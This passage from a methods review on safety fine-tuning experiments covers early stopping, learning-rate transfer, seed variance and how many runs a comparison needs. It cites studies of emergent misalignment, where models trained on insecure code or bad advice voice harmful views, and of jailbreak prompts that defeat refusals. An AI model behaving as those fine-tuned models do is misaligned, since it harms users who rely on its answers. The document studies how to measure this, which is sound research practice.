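*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured the effect of continuing only the runs that lead after 20% of training. The study trained a language model with 124 million weights 72 times, using six seeds for each combination of three learning rates, two lengths for the final decay phase and two versions of the training code. For each seed, it compared the best continued run with the best of all 12. The difference in final loss is the regret, measured in nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms.

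| Rule | Average regret (nats) | Share of full compute |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the leader at 20% | 0.060 | 0.27 |
| Continue the top three at 20% | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| Defer close calls, then continue three | 0 | 0.625 |

Under the defer rule, all 12 runs continue to 50% of training before the cut if the gap between third and fourth place is below 0.006 nats. The gap was that small for all six seeds, so the rule always applied. It removed the regret, but that regret was already smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.006 nats. Keeping three runs instead of one gave a much larger benefit for the extra compute.

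The early leader did badly here largely because the researchers made the outcome hard to predict, with a decay phase and a code change that took effect only after the 20% mark. The effect of learning rate was much easier to predict. The early loss correctly ordered all 60 pairs of runs that differed only in learning rate and finished measurably apart. But the test covered only three rates, each twice the last, in pretraining runs of 500 steps.

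Zhao and colleagues also replayed published sweeps. In ten fine-tuning sweeps from one project, continuing only the early leader used 28% of the compute and, on average, came within 1% of the best final loss, measured against the sweep's loss range. Three other fine-tuning sweeps required continuing a quarter of the runs, which used 42% of the compute. Language models that predicted final losses did no better than this rule on fine-tuning, but they helped when a written description revealed a change that the early curve could not show. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly ordered all 36 pairs that differed in the code change, while choosing the early leader was right 46% of the time.

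These results concern loss, and a run's loss after 20% of training may reveal little about how safe the finished model will be.

### Finding the rate with a smaller training job

Another way to save compute is to search on a cheap stand-in and train the full model only once. Language models consist of a stack of similar layers called blocks. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed testing the learning rates while training only the last block and freezing the others, then scaling the best rate for the full model. If η₁ is the best rate for one block, the best rate for k blocks is roughly

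η₁ / k, when training keeps the weights in 32-bit precision, or

η₁ / √k, when it applies updates directly to 16-bit weights.

For a coding model with 32 blocks, the search in 32-bit precision found a learning rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which gives 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the full model. In 16-bit precision, the search found 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which gives 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the full model.

Each block contributes a similar amount to the fall in loss, so k blocks reduce the loss by an amount proportional to kη per step, where η is the learning rate. Keeping that reduction steady as k grows requires η to shrink as 1/k. With 16-bit weights, however, rounding erases the smallest updates, and the share that survives grows with η. The reduction is then proportional to kη², so η has to shrink as 1/√k instead.

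The frozen blocks give the same outputs at every learning rate, so the sweep needs to compute them only once. Suppose a forward pass through one block takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2. Training all 32 blocks then takes 96 units per token, and a sweep of 16 rates takes 1,536. The stand-in, which trains only one block, takes 31 units for the frozen blocks, 48 for the 16 trials and 96 for the final run, or 175 in total. With the output layer included, the stand-in uses about one-eighth as much compute as the full sweep. In timed tests on a single powerful GPU, the reduction in time was about threefold for five rates and tenfold for 20.

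The method transfers only the learning rate, and where the peak is flat, noise may determine which rate it selects. In reinforcement learning, each trial generates its own training text, so trials can't reuse the same frozen outputs and the theoretical saving per trial is less than threefold. The 1/k rule also doesn't apply to LoRA, whose best rate fell roughly as 1/√k even in 32-bit precision.

A bigger limitation for safety work is that the stand-in estimates which learning rate gives the lowest training loss. It doesn't show how refusals change with the rate. The transferred rate can be the centre of a grid, but the safety scores still have to come from full runs.

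Using a smaller model as the stand-in can hide the behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Of the 12 open models trained with two seeds each, only two showed the effect with both seeds, and these had 235 and 671 billion weights. A sweep on a model with 8 billion weights would probably have found nothing to refine.

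### Refining on task loss or on safety

Refining on task loss and then measuring safety shows how safe the model is at the settings an ordinary user would probably choose. Refining on the safety score instead finds the settings that do the most or least damage, which suits a search for the worst case. The most extreme score will overstate the true result because it is partly due to chance, so the chosen setting needs to be rerun with fresh seeds.

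A third option is to refine wherever the safety score changes fastest. In the earlier invented example of compliance with harmful requests, the seven-rate grid would give 2% at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 16% at 10⁻⁴ and 30% at 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Refining around the accuracy peak would add two more scores of 30%. Adding 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ instead would give about 4% and 28%, which locates the rise more precisely with the same number of runs.

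The choice of signal would matter less if task loss reliably predicted safety, and there is some evidence that it does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and found no run that was clearly safer at a similar or lower loss. But in some of their other experiments, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, after which it was no longer useful for telling runs apart.

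Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no relationship for insecure code, with an average correlation of 0.07 between task progress and their alignment score. The difference may come from the training data. When they trained models on reckless medical advice, which is closer to the harms their test measures, misalignment appeared after 39% of the task learning on average, compared with 93% for code. Financial advice may resemble medical advice in this respect. Task loss is therefore a questionable guide when the safety test covers behaviour very unlike the training task.

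### Behaviour that appears late

Early stopping is especially risky when the behaviour of interest develops after the model has learned its task. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in seven code-training runs, each lasting about 40 steps. They compared each run with the same model trained on secure code.

| Last checkpoint before misalignment | Task learned by then (%) | Model | Seed |
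|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 93.3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 |
| Step 8 | 100.0 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 |
| Step 12 | 75.1 | Qwen3-235B | 200 |
| Step 24 | 96.6 | Qwen3-235B | 100 |
| Step 28 | 87.2 | Llama-3.1-70B | 200 |
| Step 32 | 100.0 | Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 |
| Step 36 | 98.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 |

A cut at 20% of training would come at step 8, when none of the seven showed a statistically significant effect. Waiting until 50%, as in the defer rule, would still miss four of them. Ranking the runs by their safety scores at step 8 would mostly reflect noise. The seed also matters, since Qwen3-235B remained safe until step 24 with one seed and until step 12 with the other.

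These exact timings may not hold for other data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Early scores can also overstate lasting damage. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness often peaked early.

A safety sweep can still save compute by stopping runs that have clearly broken, such as those that produce gibberish at very high learning rates. It can also train every condition to a moderate length and extend only some runs. For example, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of harmless fine-tuning data, made its main comparison at 300 steps and extended selected runs to 1,000 to see whether the loss of safety persisted. Choosing which runs to extend at random, or before seeing any scores, avoids selecting them based on their early results.

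If a sweep does use successive halving, finishing a few of the discarded runs is a way to check the cuts. In the 16-run example, finishing two of the runs dropped at step 50 would add 1,500 steps, for a total of 3,900. That is less than a third of the steps needed to finish all 16 runs. If a discarded run is among the least safe, the cuts were too early.

### When the claim covers the whole curve

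Refinement is the wrong method when the claim covers a whole range of learning rates. For example, a gap anywhere in the range weakens a null claim. Nine runs can form an even grid from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², with each rate 2.37 times the previous one. If seven of those runs form a coarse grid and the other two refine around the peak, neighboring rates differ by a factor of 3.16 over most of the range, and the extra detail is around a peak that the claim isn't about. Early stopping also leaves gaps, because a discarded run provides no final safety score for its setting.

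As with adaptive search, refining separately for each dataset makes comparisons harder, because the datasets often have only the coarse rates in common. Running every added rate on every dataset fixes this but reduces the saving. With three datasets whose best rates all differ, each could need as many as six added rates, making 39 runs in total, the same as three even grids of 13.

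## Variation between random seeds and how many to run

To judge whether one condition is safer than another, a researcher needs to know how much safety scores vary between seeds and how many repeat runs it takes to tell a real difference from that variation.

### Three sources of noise

Training randomness comes mainly from choices the seed fixes, such as data order. Answers also vary because chat models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, which removes this variation. The choice of questions adds noise because a benchmark is only a sample of the harmful requests people could make, and another sample would be easier or harder to refuse.

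| Source | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Retrain with new seeds | More seeds |
| Answers | Ask one model the same questions again | More answers per question |
| Questions | Compare scores across questions | More questions |

Most published error bars leave out variation between training runs. For a score p on N questions with one answer each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which covers variation from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. A compliance rate of 77.5% on 440 requests has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. All 440 answers come from one set of weights, so the standard error doesn't include variation between seeds, even if another seed would have produced a model that complies with 73% or 82% of requests.

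A larger test set may not reduce the variation between seeds. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the speech model Granite-Speech-2B with six seeds and measured how unequally it transcribed different groups of speakers. When they rebalanced their accent test set and enlarged it from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the error bar over recordings shrank to a ninth of its width, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

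*SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety training method, lacked the resources to retrain every model, so it generated five sets of answers from one trained adapter and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured the variation from retraining and from generating new outputs for an image generator, using about 25 trained networks and ten sets of images from each. Retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as far as generating new images did.

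Recent safety work still has this gap. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) covers 104 model-dataset combinations with one seed each, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates don't capture all the variation between training runs.

Repeats are useful only if the seed changes something. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), one method scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. Identical scores may mean that the seed didn't affect the data order or the starting weights. Comparing the loss over the first few steps of two runs with different seeds is a quick check.

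### Fraser's five seeds

Fraser and colleagues (June 2025) measured seed variation directly on a safety benchmark. Of their 150 checkpoints, 100 came from training two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on Alpaca for five epochs, with five seeds for each model-dataset pair. The other 50 came from the controls trained on Llama's own answers. Fraser and colleagues scored the models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

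The nine-point gap between seeds, the widest in the study, came from Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs. At a temperature of 0.7, its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap probably comes from randomness in sampling the answers, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.020 at this score. The scores still varied at a temperature of zero, where only the seed could make a difference.

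Fraser and colleagues also ran the benchmark five times on a single fine-tuned model and five times on the original. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more, so the variation in the original model's scores is a poor guide to the noise after training.

Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca substantially raised harmfulness for both models, and this effect was large enough to be clear despite the variation between seeds. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have found the opposite.

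### Larger models and other measures

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found similar variation in a much larger model. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and training recipes. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every data and recipe effect they had measured was no larger than that range.

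The reported sampling error from 1,000 test items is ±3.4 points, and the reported training variation is roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a conventional 95% interval, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times that.

Two of the three runs nearly matched and one fell far below them, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. If a third of all runs fail this way, there is a 30% chance that none of three seeds will show the problem. The noise also depended on the measure. With the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, and its typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The standard deviation of accuracy is therefore not a reliable estimate of the standard deviation of compliance.

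Seeds can also change how common a safety problem appears to be. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, two showed statistically significant emergent misalignment with one seed, and five did with the other. The three extra models had also shifted toward misalignment with the first seed, but by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning models on standard language-understanding tasks with five seeds. No seed was consistently best, despite a common belief that seed 42 is lucky. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22).

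### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose two conditions have n seeds each and the standard deviation between seeds is σ. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A conventional test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

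n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ² seeds per condition.

Fraser's widest gap, a range of 0.09 across five seeds, gives an estimate of σ. The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations, so σ is about 0.039. Detecting a difference of 0.05 then takes 15.7 × 0.039²/0.05² = 9.6 seeds per condition, which rounds up to 10.

| True difference | Seeds per condition if σ is 0.039 | If σ is 0.02 |
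|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 27 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 60 | 16 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of seeds you need. The formula assumes σ is known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, which adds about one seed per condition. This correction matters most for the smallest entries in the table.

An effect claim that compares fine-tuned models with the original needs fewer runs. The original model has no training variation in this experiment, so the formula has no factor of 2 and gives 5 seeds in total for a difference of 0.05, or about 7 with a t-test.

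Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per condition, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes almost 100. Verma stresses that σ must be the standard deviation between independent runs, because using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error over questions gives a meaningless answer.

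Ginjala and colleagues used their speech results, published in September 2026, to work out how many seeds to run. Their measure is the error rate for the worst-served group divided by the rate for the best-served group, and their target is a difference of 0.5 in that ratio.

| Speaker groups compared | Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | 1.219 | 94 |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 |
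| Gender | 0.193 | 3 |

They say the entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude and read 94 as "more than anyone will train". The number of seeds needed also depends on the training data. On a different measure of the gap between groups, the seed had a larger effect than the other factor in the experiment, but most of that difference disappeared when the amount of speech was doubled and made more varied. A researcher who changes the dataset therefore needs a new estimate of σ.

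Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a target of 90% power, which raises the factor from 15.7 to about 21. They would have needed about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both numbers were beyond their budget.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that one 4-bit training setup had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which reduced the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. But changing the training setup also changes the experiment, so this suits a safety study only if the claim is about models trained that way.

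### How uncertain the standard deviation is

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value runs between these multiples of the estimate.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

If five runs give an estimated standard deviation of 0.039, the true value could be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.112, and detecting a difference of 0.05 could take anywhere from 4 to 79 seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

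Fraser's figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because 0.09 was the largest range in the study. The study had 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at each temperature. If all 20 had the same standard deviation and varied independently, the largest range would typically be about four standard deviations. σ would then be about 0.022, and 4 seeds would be enough. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so the best estimate of σ is probably between 0.022 and 0.039, which makes ten seeds a cautious plan.

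Pooling runs from several conditions improves the estimate of σ when the conditions have similar spreads. Three conditions with five seeds each give an interval for σ from 0.72 to 1.65 times the estimate, narrower than the interval from ten runs of a single condition. A researcher can also start with five seeds, estimate σ and then decide how many more to run, as long as that decision doesn't depend on which condition is ahead.

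### More seeds or more answers

Once training is finished, extra answers usually take much less compute than another run. The best balance depends on the two costs and the two variances. Let each run cost c_t to train and c_e for each answer, including grading. Let σ_s² be the variance between seeds and σ_a² the variance of a single answer's score. With n seeds and m answers per run, the variance of a condition's average score is

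σ_s²/n + σ_a²/(nm).

A budget B pays for n = B/(c_t + mc_e) runs. Substituting this for n gives a variance of

(1/B) × [c_tσ_s² + c_eσ_a² + mc_eσ_s² + c_tσ_a²/m].

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √[(c_t/c_e) × (σ_a²/σ_s²)].

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses a formula of this form to divide a budget between AI-written research programs and runs of each program, and credits it to a 1977 work by Cochran. The budget cancels out of the formula, so a researcher with a larger budget should run more seeds and keep the number of answers per run the same.

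For a score of 0.775, the variance of one answer is 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.174. Fraser's spread gives a total variance of about 0.0015. Randomness in the answers accounts for 0.174/440, or about 0.0004, which leaves a variance of about 0.0011 between seeds. If a short training run uses as much compute as 1,000 answers, the best number of answers per run, m, is √(1,000 × 0.174/0.0011), or about 400. If it uses as much as 10,000 answers, the best m is about 1,260.

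Here is what a budget worth 14,400 answers buys when a run costs 1,000.

| Answers per run | Seeds | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0.015 |
| 440 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.033 |

Asking each of SORRY-Bench's 440 questions once is close to the best choice for this example. Using almost the whole budget on answers from one run nearly triples the error, and a researcher with a single run can't estimate that error.

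### The error that shared questions leave behind

The formula assumes that all answers are independent, as if each run used a new set of questions. In practice, every model is tested on the same benchmark. If its questions happen to be unusually easy to refuse, all the scores will be too low, and averaging over more seeds will not correct them.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in small grid worlds, treats this as a separate component of the variance, with maps in place of questions. For n seeds, Q questions and k answers to each, the variance of the average is

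σ_s²/n + σ_q²/Q + σ_sq²/(nQ) + σ_a²/(nQk).

Here σ_q² measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, σ_sq² measures how much a question's relative difficulty changes from seed to seed, and σ_a² now covers only the variation between answers to the same question. The second term doesn't contain n, so running more seeds doesn't reduce it. If σ_q² is 0.12 and Q is 440, the questions alone contribute a standard error of 0.017. Adding the seed variance of 0.0011 gives a total standard error of about 0.020 with 10 seeds and 0.017 with 100.

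Models fine-tuned with different seeds seem to struggle with the same questions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small models safety training with different seeds and tested them on prompts designed to defeat refusals. Models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety-training seeds failed on almost exactly the same prompts. The failures of models from separate pretraining runs overlapped noticeably less, so fine-tuning one base model with more seeds doesn't show how another would behave.

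Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also points out that when experiments vary the training seed on a fixed benchmark, the spread of their results leaves out question noise, just as an error bar over questions leaves out training noise. Leaving out question noise matters if the claim is about harmful requests in general, but a claim about only these 440 requests has no question error.

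The remedy is to use more questions. One answer to each of 880 questions is better than two answers to each of 440, because it reduces both kinds of error. Comparisons between two conditions are less affected, since a question that is equally hard under both cancels out of the difference. For a 164-question programming test, Wang estimates that comparing two models question by question lowers the standard error of their difference from 6 points to 4, and that also averaging many answers per question lowers it to 1 or 2. But more seeds could not have resolved the disagreement that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found between two sets of harmful prompts, because those sets measure somewhat different things.

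### Using the same seeds in both conditions

A researcher can train both conditions with seeds 1 to 10 and compare them seed by seed. If seed 3 happens to produce a harmful model in both, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared bad luck. With ρ for the correlation between the two conditions' scores across seeds, and equal spreads, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

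so the number of seeds needed falls to 15.7σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ². In the earlier example, 10 seeds per condition become 5 if ρ is 0.5. Nothing changes if ρ is zero, and if ρ is −0.3 the requirement rises to 13.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in an economic simulator in which a government learns tax policy. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With 22 seeds for each of two policies, the 95% interval for the change in a wealth-inequality index was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, which indicates that inequality fell. Without pairing, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which is also consistent with no change or a small increase.

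Fine-tuning runs don't share a simulated economy, so correlations this high are less certain. The speech study provides some evidence. Ginjala and colleagues trained models at three levels of audio compression, using the same three seeds at each level. For one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation and compression explained 8.3%. A standard analysis-of-variance calculation from these figures gives a correlation of about 0.9 between results that share a seed. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the gap between age groups. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on only three seeds.

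All those runs used the same recordings, so a shared seed could give them the same training order. Pairing runs by seed may well help for similar reasons when comparing ordinary fine-tuning with a defence on the same dataset. With Dolly and Alpaca, a shared seed still fixes the starting LoRA matrices, but the tenth example in one run is unrelated to the tenth in the other. No seed was consistently good across language tasks, which also suggests that results from the same seed are only weakly correlated across datasets.

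When the correlation is zero, pairing does not increase the variance, but a paired t-test on ten seeds has 9 degrees of freedom instead of 18, so it needs a slightly larger difference to reach significance. Sharma describes pairing as having no downside in this case, which is true only of the variance. Reusing seeds takes no extra compute, but researchers should decide before seeing the results whether to analyse them in pairs, since choosing the more favourable analysis afterwards raises the rate of false findings.

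### When one seed is enough

Verma defends using a single seed for some measurements. One example is the average length of accepted drafts in a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft words and a larger model accept or reject them. Verma measured this length once and put the error at about two points, because the length varied little from prompt to prompt and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures.

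This reasoning is sound for a claim about one finished model, but results can be stable within a run and still vary widely between runs. Ginjala's six seeds gave error rates within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like the training data. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. Good validation results therefore don't show that a seed is typical. Verma also rules out relying on a single seed for claims of small gains from training or claims that a method is stable, and reports retracting a one-seed claim that 4-bit training loses no quality.

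For safety work, one seed is enough when a company tests the exact model it will release, since no other seed's model will reach users. One seed can also be enough to refute a claim of resistance, or when an effect is far larger than any plausible seed variation. For example, the rise from 0.3% to 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca is about four times Fraser's standard deviation of 3.9 points, if that figure carries over to their model.

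### Bethard's objection to varying only the seed

Running more seeds doesn't automatically make a comparison fair. In the opinion paper *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) sorted 85 language-processing papers by how they used seeds and judged that 48 used them in risky ways. Half of the 48 fixed a single seed, often citing reproducibility. The other half compared methods by varying only the seed.

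Bethard argues that fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result, because software and graphics processors can behave differently from run to run. Chang and colleagues found an extreme case when they repeated a pretraining run on their own machines with its original seed. The new models failed on the same prompts as the original barely more often than models with different seeds did. Short fine-tuning runs have less time to diverge, but a recorded seed is still weaker evidence than a second run.

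The objection to varying only the seed is that it doesn't show which method can produce the best model or which is better in general. To find the best model, Bethard would tune the seed along with every other hyperparameter. Runs at one learning rate are also inadequate for a general comparison, because they are a small, biased sample of the models each method can produce, however many seeds they cover.

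The second half of this argument applies directly to safety. Ten seeds at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can show that one defence beats another at that rate, but the ranking may still reverse at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Bethard's criticism doesn't undermine a claim limited to a stated setting, however, and without repeated runs at that setting a researcher can't tell an effect of the learning rate from chance.

Choosing the best-performing seed makes sense for a developer who will deploy that model and test it again on fresh questions. It is harder to justify in a safety comparison, because someone who adopts a published defence will train with a new seed. The best of ten runs overstates the protection they should expect, so the average and spread across all ten are more useful to them.

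## More settings or more repeats within one condition

A researcher with one dataset and 20 runs can try 20 learning rates once each, ten rates twice each, or four rates five times each. The three plans take the same compute if all runs are the same length. Here is how they compare for rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², where σ is the standard deviation across seeds at one setting.

| Plan | Grid ratio | Standard error at each rate | 95% interval for σ, as multiples of the estimate |
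|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rates, one run each | 1.44 | σ | No direct estimate |
| 10 rates, two runs each | 2.15 | 0.71σ | 0.70 to 1.75 |
| 4 rates, five runs each | 10 | 0.45σ | 0.74 to 1.52 |

With 20 rates, one is always within a factor of 1.2 of the peak. The researcher can't easily tell which one, because neighbouring rates perform almost equally and the noise in each score isn't reduced by averaging. With four rates, the averages are more precise, but the peak may be a factor of 3.16 from the nearest rate. On Gemma, being that far from the peak lowered LoRA's accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

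The 20-rate plan also shows the shape of a curve better. In the invented example where compliance rises from 2% to 30% between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, that plan has four runs on the slope. The four-rate plan gives averages near 2%, 16%, 30% and 30%, which would fit a sudden jump near 10⁻⁴ just as well as a gradual climb from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

Only repeated runs of the same setting measure the noise directly. With 20 settings run once each, the researcher has to fit a curve and treat the scatter around it as noise, but that scatter also includes any error in the curve.

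### The case for many settings

If the curve is smooth, single runs at neighbouring rates can replace repeats at one rate. The average of five neighbouring runs has a standard error of 0.45σ, the same as the average of five repeats. In the 20-rate plan, five neighbouring rates span a factor of 4.3, and if the curve is nearly straight over that span, their average is also a fair estimate for the middle rate.

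Ecologists have argued for years about this choice, which they face when studying how plants or animals respond to a continuous variable such as temperature. A gradient design samples many levels of the variable, often once each, while a replicated design samples a few levels several times. Kreyling, Schweiger and colleagues (2018), in *To replicate, or not to replicate*, compared the two in computer simulations and two purpose-built experiments. In the simulations they knew the true response, so they could check how well each design recovered it. Sampling as many levels as possible, with no repeats, gave the best predictions at every noise level and for every response shape they tried, including straight, humped and levelling-off ones.

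Chalcraft (2019), in *To replicate, or not to replicate – that should not be a question*, replied that the simulations used a faulty measure of success, R², which can be high when predictions rise and fall with the truth, even if they are far from it. If true compliance at three rates is 5%, 10% and 15%, predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% get a perfect R² of 1.

The two sides then worked together on new simulations. Schweiger, Garthen and colleagues (2026), in *How to optimally allocate sampling effort in experimental ecology*, drew between 6 and 96 samples from six known curves, with up to 32 repeats per level, and simulated each design 1,000 times. They scored the predictions in three ways. These are the shares of cases in which trading levels for repeats made a significant difference, at the noise level they considered realistic.

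| Measure of accuracy | Repeats made predictions worse | Repeats made predictions better |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 94% | 0% |
| Chalcraft's measure | 33% | 0% |
| Root mean square error | 39% | 3% |

Chalcraft's objection therefore weakens the 2018 result without reversing it. On the stricter measures, choosing between more levels and more repeats usually made no detectable difference, and where it did, more levels nearly always did better. Schweiger and colleagues recommend more levels when the curve is complex or its shape is unknown, but accept that repeats can help when the shape is simple and known in advance. Evenly spaced levels generally did best.

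The best choice between more settings and more repeats depends on the shape of the relationship between learning rate and compliance. If compliance rises linearly with the logarithm of the learning rate, the standard error of the fitted slope is σ/√Σ(x − x̄)², where x is each run's position in powers of ten and x̄ is the average position. That gives 0.25σ for 20 single runs, 0.23σ for ten pairs and 0.20σ for four groups of five. The four-rate plan is the most precise in this case because it puts more of its runs at the ends of the range.

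Earlier simulations in *Optimizing sampling approaches along ecological gradients* (Schweiger, Irl and colleagues, 2016) favoured a compromise between more locations and more repeats. They separated random error from systematic error, which affects a whole location, so repeats there can't average it out. When systematic error was under control, 10 to 15 locations with three repeats each gave the best predictions. When systematic error is large, the paper recommends few repeats or none. A sweep has systematic error if, say, the software changes halfway through and the researcher has run the learning rates in ascending order. Shuffling the order of the runs turns most of that error into random error.

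### What dose-response studies add

Toxicologists fit curves that look much more like a safety sweep. Their standard model for the response to a dose x is

f(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + (x/e)^b),

where c and d are the two levels at which the response flattens out, e is the dose halfway between them and b controls the steepness. With learning rate in place of dose, this describes the invented compliance curve well.

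If the researcher already knows b and e, the most efficient design is the four-by-five plan, which puts a quarter of the observations at each of four doses, two at the extremes and one on either side of the midpoint. *Simple, robust and near optimal designs* (Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider, 2026) shows how quickly this advantage disappears when the guess is wrong. If the true midpoint is about three times the guess and the slope is somewhat shallower, efficiency falls to about 80%. If the midpoint is 6.4 times the guess and b is 1.6 times as large, efficiency falls below 30%, so the experiment needs more than three times as many observations as a well-placed one.

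They recommend ten dose levels instead: an untreated control, the highest feasible dose, and eight doses around the best guess of the midpoint, each 2.72 times the one before. This design also works for fine-tuning. Eight learning rates with that ratio span a factor of about 1,100, enough to cover roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and the original model serves as the control, which requires no training. But the formula assumes that compliance moves from one level to another and stays there. A rise and fall across learning rates, like the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw across epochs, would not fit it.

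A review of real toxicology data also found that curve fitting succeeded more often with more dose groups and fewer animals in each. *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments* cautions that a test for poor fit has less power when the groups are small. Some of those curves may have passed only because the groups were too small to reveal a poor fit. Twenty single runs have the same weakness, since without repeats a researcher can't tell a poor fit from noise.

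### Cliffs and split seeds

The argument for single runs assumes a smooth curve and similar noise at every setting. Learning-rate sweeps can violate both.

Accuracy on Gemma fell from 19.8% to 1.5% between learning rates of 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 3.6 × 10⁻³. Averaging neighbouring runs gives misleading results near a drop that steep. If three neighbouring rates score 20% and the next two score zero, the five-run average is 12%, although the middle rate scores 20%. Fitted polynomials, which the ecologists used, can't follow a near-vertical drop without distorting the curve elsewhere. This is a reason to plot every score and fit the curve only to rates below the drop, but it doesn't favour a four-rate grid, which would locate the drop only to within a factor of ten. Twenty rates locate it to within a factor of 1.44, unless a run that failed by chance is mistaken for the drop.

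Seeds that split into two outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose that at some learning rate two thirds of runs end with 2% compliance and one third end with 30%. The average is 11.3%, but no run scores close to that. A single run shows only one of the outcomes. Two runs disagree 44% of the time, and five runs include both outcomes 86% of the time. With one run at each of twenty settings, the scores would jump between the two levels, and a smooth curve drawn through them would make an occasional large effect look like a consistent moderate one. The one low score among Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds may reflect such a split.

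Noise also varies along the curve. Even if seeds made no difference, the standard error from 440 answers would be 0.7 percentage points for a model that complies with 2% of requests and 2.4 points for one that complies with 50%. Variation between seeds may well be greatest on the steep part of the curve, where a small difference in training changes the score a lot.

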